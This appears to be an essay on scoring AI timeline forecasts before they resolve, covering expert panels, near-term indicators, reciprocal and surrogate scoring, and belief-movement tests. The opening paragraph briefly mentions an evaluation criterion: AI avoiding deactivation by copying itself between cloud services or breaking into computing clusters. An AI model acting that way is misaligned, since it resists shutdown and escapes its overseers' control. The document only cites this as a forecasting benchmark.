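The best question for narrowing the gap was whether the evaluator ARC Evals (now METR) would find before 2030 that AI had certain abilities to operate on its own. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. One requirement was that AI could avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment, but it was unclear whether copying itself between cloud services would count or whether it had to break into secure computing clusters, which would be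 far harder.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining 95%. The two sides disagreed more about what happens after 2030: how long AI will take to far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and worried participants from the many species that died out after humans arrived. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the medians were much closer, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

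### From risk to timelines

These studies concern catastrophe, so their numbers don't carry over to arrival dates. An estimate of AI risk depends on when powerful AI will arrive, what goals it will have, and how well society can defend itself. Learning in 2030 that AI is very capable would therefore settle only part of a disagreement about risk. It should settle much more of a disagreement about timelines, particularly if one side expected no such AI until the 2050s. Near-term questions could therefore probably close more than 5% of the gap between people who disagree about timelines.

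The method carries over to AI timelines. Two people with different timelines can each give a probability for an indicator, and say what they would believe about the arrival date if it happens and if it doesn't. For example, Ana gives a 60% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and Ben gives 10%. Suppose they each give the same probability for the indicator that AI matches professionals on 90% of freelance projects by the end of 2027.

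| Chance of transformative AI before 2030 | Now | If the indicator happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben, if he thinks the indicator matters | 10% | 37% | 7% |
| Ben, if he thinks it is irrelevant | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If Ben thinks the indicator matters, the 50-point gap shrinks whichever way the question resolves, to either 43 or 23 points. The expected gap is 35 points using Ana's probabilities and 25 using Ben's. If Ben thinks the indicator is irrelevant, the gap grows to 70 points if the event happens. The question is equally good at showing who is better at predicting freelance work in both cases, but it helps settle the argument about transformative AI only in the first.

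The Lifland and Erdil problem comes up here too, which suggests asking forecasters directly about the link between benchmark scores and useful work. If one person thinks that high scores soon lead to useful work and another doesn't, they could each forecast how much paid work AI will do a year after it passes a certain score. They might give very different answers even if they agree on when AI will reach that score.

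### The expert panel in 2026

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has answered questions every month since 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that questioning one group repeatedly may help identify who responds best to new evidence, which surveying different people each time can't do.

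The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again the next spring. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, before any long-run question had resolved. Many individual forecasts changed more than these averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

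LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Allowing for the other 20%, the date by which AGI is as likely as not would be around 2057, though this is a rough figure because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047.

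Some of LEAP's other figures have confused readers. For one of them, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress, and their average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030, but corrected its wording after a critic pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

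Several near-term forecasts already look too low. In a spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. The longest such tasks were 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the length doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo assumed in April, it would reach eight hours about five and a half months after the Mythos result.

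An earlier miss was larger. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get at least five right about one time in six. The score is therefore stronger evidence that the 2026 forecast was too low than that AI made five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

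These misses suggest that the panel underestimates how fast AI improves on tests, but they don't show how far off its AGI date is. A panelist who predicted AGI in 2050 because they think offices and laboratories are harder to automate than programming tests could accept all these results and keep that date. The institute plans to identify the most accurate panelists and examine their beliefs about other topics. This would repeat the 2022 tournament's comparison, but with many more questions about AI.

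### The Riemann hypothesis and the two-year rule

LEAP experts forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The question seemed a good way to separate people who think AI can make deep discoveries from people who don't. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, the top quarter of experts gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter 10% or less.

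On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

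Yet the LEAP question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as no. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution from late 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland noticed this and gave 2% for 2027, so his Brier penalty will be 0.0004. Someone who correctly foresaw that AI would solve a problem in 2026, but overlooked the rule and said 90%, will receive a penalty of 0.81.

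The 2030 question is still open. Mayland gave it 40%, twice the median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. A yes would favour him over the median expert by 2 to 1. But Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper, which may slow publication, and the Clay Institute took more than seven years after publication to recognise the only problem people had solved before.

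The panelists' written reasons provide better feedback than the official answer will. Some gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and they were right about the rule. Others argued that current AI systems could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for problems like these, or that the task needed an entirely new kind of AI. The proof is strong evidence against the second group's arguments, and we can say so before 2030. Scoring only the probabilities would give both groups the same score.

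Forecasters elsewhere were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. With a constant yearly risk, a median of 2035 implies only about a 1% chance of a proof before the end of 2026. If a rival had published a forecast of 10%, the proof would have favored the rival's forecast by about 10 to 1.

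How much this should shorten anyone's timeline depends on the link between mathematics and other work. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Someone with longer timelines can answer that a computer can check a proof line by line, but most work can't be checked that way. If both expected AI to master checkable problems first, the proof does little to show which of them is right. They could learn more from forecasting how soon the same methods will speed up work whose results take months to judge.

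## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Near-term questions shorten the wait for feedback but don't eliminate it. Other methods can score a forecast immediately by comparing it with other people's forecasts, with the forecaster's own earlier forecasts, or with questions whose answers someone already knows. Ana's claim that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 is hard to score with any of these methods if most skilled forecasters say 10%.

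### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts on questions that may be impossible to settle. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and their prize falls as the squared distance between their prediction and that median grows. The organiser can pay out as soon as both groups have answered.

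These rules don't give forecasters an obvious reason to look for the truth. Suppose three people have to say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. All three could answer zero, because anyone who gave a different answer alone would lose the prize. But if one person always does the serious modelling, and the other two know it, only 500 million can win. The other two then have to do the modelling as well, provided they all expect careful work to lead to the same figure.

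Karger and colleagues also model forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize. Let x be a forecaster's best estimate and y the answer she expects from the others. If α is the weight she gives to the truth and π the weight she gives to the prize, her best report is

f = (αx + πy) / (α + π)

When she has no reason to think the others will be too high or too low, y equals x and she should report what she believes. A bigger prize then encourages more effort without distorting anyone's answer.

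She may have such a reason, though, if she thinks the others are biased or knows something they don't. She may also do too little work, or arrange her answers with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people with good records, keeping teams anonymous, using more than two groups, and having judges rate the written reasons. To address private knowledge, they recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the median won't move much until the finder has convinced about half of the team.

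### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first group could win $100 for being close to the actual outcomes, the second could win it for being close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third could win it in a lottery. The table gives each group's median error (lower is better) on a scale where the lottery group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

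| Basis of the reward | Error of best estimates | Error across the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

For best estimates, reciprocal scoring gave almost all of the improvement that scoring against outcomes did, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On the second measure, it gave about two-thirds of the improvement, and the difference was significant (p = 0.03).

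Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this experiment didn't test the method as proposed, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of better forecasters rather than those of people like themselves. Participants who assumed the panel would be nearly right had a good reason to look for the truth. Lehmann considers the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which the organiser scores each forecast against a stand-in for the truth, such as the average of everyone's forecasts.

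The second experiment did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, about two dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 possible policies, such as a national mask mandate or closing schools. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers had differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

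Agreement between teams doesn't show that either was right. The forecasters expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021 if there were no new policies. The actual figures were just under 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The ranking of policies may still have been good, but nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy.

Evidence for related methods is thin too. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that it is too early to recommend them for practical use. In one experiment on rare events, proxy scoring improved accuracy as much as the Brier score did. In another experiment, participants paid by a related method soon learned to coordinate on false answers when they played repeatedly, and those paid a flat fee were more honest.

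### Who scored well in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score to the whole group.

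| Median forecast for 2100 | Whole group | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI causes human extinction, experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, experts | 12% | 3% |

If people who predict other people's forecasts well also predict the world well, these figures support the lower estimates of risk. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100. The top fifth of the experts was also only five people.

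The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

The link between good scores and low estimates could also arise without foresight. Karger and colleagues report in their published account of the tournament that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Suppose the true median forecast is 0.4%, and everybody guesses halfway between that and their own view. Someone who believes 0.1% guesses 0.25%, an error of 0.15 percentage points. Someone who believes 10% guesses 5.2%, an error of 4.8 points. The more worried person scores much worse, and would do so even if 10% were the correct probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting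 Existential Risks”* adds that good predictors of others gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe, which suggests that their scores had little to do with special insight into AI.

### The price of disagreeing

Reciprocal scoring works worst for people like Ana, who know that their view is unusual. If the reference group says 10%, she receives a penalty of (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25, for reporting her honest 60% and no penalty for copying the group. When forecasts are scored against the outcome, copying the group instead raises her expected penalty by 0.25, because by her own beliefs the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.49 for reporting 10%.

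Under the formula above, Ana reports 35% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and 20% if she cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Readers can't distinguish her 20% from that of someone who believes 20%, and they may mistake the narrower spread of answers for growing agreement. Proxy scoring has the same defect whenever a forecaster can guess the average. This mattered less in the Covid experiment, because few people could have known beforehand what a dozen strangers would say about contact tracing. But anyone who follows AI knows roughly what superforecasters think about short timelines.

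The organiser could choose a better reference group, but that choice largely determines the answer. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median date for advanced AI in the 2022 tournament was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. If the organiser chose staff at the leading AI companies, Ben might become the dissenter. Choosing people by their record on AI questions would be fairer, although the tournament's early results didn't clearly show which group to trust about the long run.

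Another reply is to let Ana argue with the reference group before it answers. If she persuades it to move from 10% to 30%, her penalty for honesty is only 0.09. The chance to persuade the group also gives her a reason to share private evidence she would otherwise have to ignore. The tournament offered bonuses for persuasion, but few participants changed their minds in four months. Some participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, blamed the format. Mostly anonymous teammates talked in written threads, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time the details had faded. Live conversation might work better, though the eight-week debate in 2023 didn't move people much either.

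The tournament avoids the penalty by asking forecasters for both their own forecast and a prediction of the group's. Ana can forecast 60%, predict that the group will say 10%, and get a perfect reciprocal score if it does. This would show that she knows what her critics think, which is a reason to take her more seriously. But she then gets no reward for working carefully on her own forecast.

In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. In some settings, accuracy scores can keep forecasters honest even if only some questions resolve. Lehmann notes that if an organiser collects forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate, and pays only for accuracy on the ones somebody later repeats, forecasters do best by answering honestly on all ten. This works because someone willing to pay could have any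 of the studies repeated, whereas nobody can pay for an early check on whether transformative AI will arrive before 2030.

The organiser could instead add Ana's scores on near-term questions to her reciprocal score on the distant one. If she beat her rivals by 0.01 on each of 25 near-term questions, she would make up for the 0.25 she lost by dissenting. But she would score higher if she copied the group on the distant question, because she would then keep the whole 0.25 lead. Near-term questions can help an organiser choose a good reference group, but adding their scores to the total doesn't remove the reward for conformity.

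### Surrogate scoring

Surrogate scoring replaces the missing outcome with an imperfect signal and corrects for the signal's errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, assume that the organiser knows two error rates. For an indicator due in 2027, let a be the chance that it fails to happen even though transformative AI arrives before 2030, and let b be the chance that it happens even though AI doesn't arrive. If a forecaster's Brier penalty would be S₁ with arrival and S₀ without it, the corrected penalty is

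[(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b) if the indicator happens, and

[(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b) if it doesn't.

Suppose a is 20% and b is 10%.

| Forecast | True penalty if AI arrives | True penalty if it doesn't | Corrected penalty if the indicator happens | Corrected penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Ben, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.04 | −0.10 |

The corrected penalties can fall below 0 or rise above 1, but on average they equal the penalty based on the true outcome. If AI arrives, for example, Ana's expected corrected penalty is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.16. A forecaster who accepts the error rates therefore expects the lowest penalty when she reports what she believes, however unpopular her view is. She learns her score in 2027.

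But nobody can measure these error rates, because transformative AI has never arrived, and people with different timelines disagree about them. If Ben thinks the indicator is irrelevant, he considers it equally likely whether or not transformative AI arrives, so for him a + b = 1, and the formula gives no score because it divides by zero. Ana and Ben could agree on error rates beforehand, but someone who thinks benchmarks mean little would first have to concede most of the argument.

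Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates from forecasters' answers alone, using many questions and assuming that each person makes errors at the same rate on all of them. On seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked people much as their true scores did. The method suits sets of similar tasks, like labelling hundreds of images, which a unique event doesn't provide.

### Comparing forecasts with each other

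A sequence of forecasts can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone whose probability keeps changing should, on average, become more certain.

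The proof needs only one step. If a probability changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A rational forecaster's next probability must average out at her present one, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose Ana's probability of AI before 2030 goes from 50% to 30%, back to 50%, down to 30% and back to 50%. Each of the four changes adds 0.2², or 0.04, so movement is 0.16. Her uncertainty starts and ends at 0.25. This much movement with no fall in uncertainty suggests that she is overreacting to news.

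But she may just have had a run of conflicting evidence. The two quantities are equal only on average, and a rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect total movement of 0.25 by the time the question resolves. Augenblick and Rabin prove that her total will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Ana would need 33 changes of 20 points to pass even 1.31, which would take more than eight years if she updated every quarter.

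A single sequence of forecasts can't show that someone moves too little either. A forecaster who lowers her probability from 50% to zero in equal steps over 36 months has a total movement of about 0.007, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25. A rational person might do the same if the AI could have arrived in any of those months but never did.

The test becomes useful when it combines many sequences. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 19 sequences like Ana's. They applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. This excess was fairly stable among those who made the most forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year. So Ana's updates on other subjects could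 show within months whether she tends to overreact, and readers could allow for this when she next revises her timeline.

The test misses some serious errors. If Ben says 10% every month whatever happens, his movement and his fall in uncertainty are both zero, so he passes. In simulations of 100 sequences from someone who started at 60% when the right answer was 50%, the test flagged an error 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Changes that start from exactly 50% don't affect the result either, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Opposite mistakes may also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who overreacts to each month's benchmark scores and underreacts to a major breakthrough might therefore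 pass.

The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event, but most AI forecasters publish dates instead. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of average estimates could be likely for a rational person who started out uncertain enough. Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date in 2025 and to an earlier one in 2026, but without his full distributions, nobody can tell whether he moved it too much.

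### Replaying old questions

Forecasters can practise faster on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. The organiser chooses a past date, supplies only information from before it, and scores each forecast immediately. A forecaster could answer the 109 questions needed for the earlier calibration test in a few weeks instead of eleven years.

People remember the news, so researchers can test their forecasting only on obscure past events. Language models are better subjects because their training data ends at a known date and they can answer thousands of questions about later events in a day. Developers can also use the scores to train the models. In one recent project, training a model on forecasting questions also improved its calibration on several unrelated sets of questions.

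Leaked information can easily spoil tests that ask a model to forecast past events. The model's training data may include documents from after its official cutoff, and a search tool restricted to old pages may return one that somebody has since edited. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a developer writes questions from news reports, events that happened are more likely to inspire a question than events that didn't, so a model can improve its score by giving higher probabilities to yes. If a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaks, and leaks reveal the answers to a tenth of the questions, its score improves to 0.18, which could be mistaken for a real advance. Answers to questions about future events can't leak, but somebody has to wait for them.

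Even a replay without leaks is weak evidence of whether a model can forecast transformative AI. A model whose knowledge ends in 2024 can practise only on events up to two years ahead. A model trained solely on text from before 1990 could practise on questions 30 years ahead, if its developers excluded every preface and footnote added later to the old books, but it would still be learning from technologies that may not resemble AI. Today's models were also trained on many human forecasts of AGI, so a model's agreement with experts isn't independent evidence.

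Replays could still help test Ana's method, if she can write it down. Suppose she extrapolates the length of tasks AI can do and adds an allowance for AI speeding up research. Somebody else, or a model with an early training cutoff, could apply the same rules to the data available in 2022 and see whether they would have predicted 2026. But Ana chose the rules knowing what happened, so a good result should count for less than an accurate forecast she had published in 2022.

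### Leaving the judgement to later evaluators

Forecasters could also store today's forecasts, with their reasons, for better-informed people or more capable AI systems to judge later. In 2028, for example, an evaluator could read everything available in 2026 and say what probability of AI before 2030 was reasonable given that evidence. This could separate foresight from luck, which the outcome alone can't do. The evaluator should not know the outcome, or hindsight will make it seem obvious.

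A different version asks the evaluator for an up-to-date probability and scores the old forecast against that. This is much better for dissenters than reciprocal scoring. Ana knows that today's experts say 10%, but she expects the evidence to change their minds. She might give a 60% chance that the evaluator will say 90% in 2028 and a 40% chance that it will say 15%. The weighted average is 60%, so reporting 60% gives her the best expected score. She only needs to believe that the evaluator will see the evidence and interpret it sensibly.

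One objection is that this restores the delay, since neither Ana nor the people deciding whether to trust her learn anything until the evaluator reports. If decisive evidence appears only when transformative AI arrives, an evaluator in 2028 will know little more than today's experts, and Ana will again be guessing a consensus. Capable evaluators might also arrive only with transformative AI, which would be too late to help anyone prepare for it.

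Forecasters could get feedback every year by predicting the verdict an evaluator will give next year, with that evaluator in turn rewarded for predicting the verdict a year later. This is much like selling a long-dated contract early, and it has the same weakness. If every evaluator expects the next one to favor whatever view is fashionable, they can all do so for years.

### What Ana could show by the end of 2027

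| Method | What it could show about Ana's 60% | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal or proxy scoring | Whether she knows what other skilled forecasters think | The reference group being close to the truth |
| Surrogate scoring | Whether an early indicator favours 60% over 10% | Error rates that she and Ben both accept |
| Belief-movement test | Whether she usually overreacts or underreacts to news | Many sequences of probabilities, mostly on other subjects |
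| Replayed questions | Whether her written method would have predicted recent AI progress | No leaks, and a future that resembles the recent past |
| Deferred judging in 2027 | Whether a better-informed evaluator has moved towards her | Enough new evidence by then |

If Ana is right and nearly everyone else is wrong, reciprocal and proxy scoring can't show it, because they use other people's forecasts as the standard. The belief-movement test can't either, since Ana and Ben could both pass it. Surrogate scoring and deferred judging could favour her before 2030, but only if events before then bear on the question. A successful replay would give people some reason to listen to her sooner, though it would be direct evidence only about her method, not about the date.
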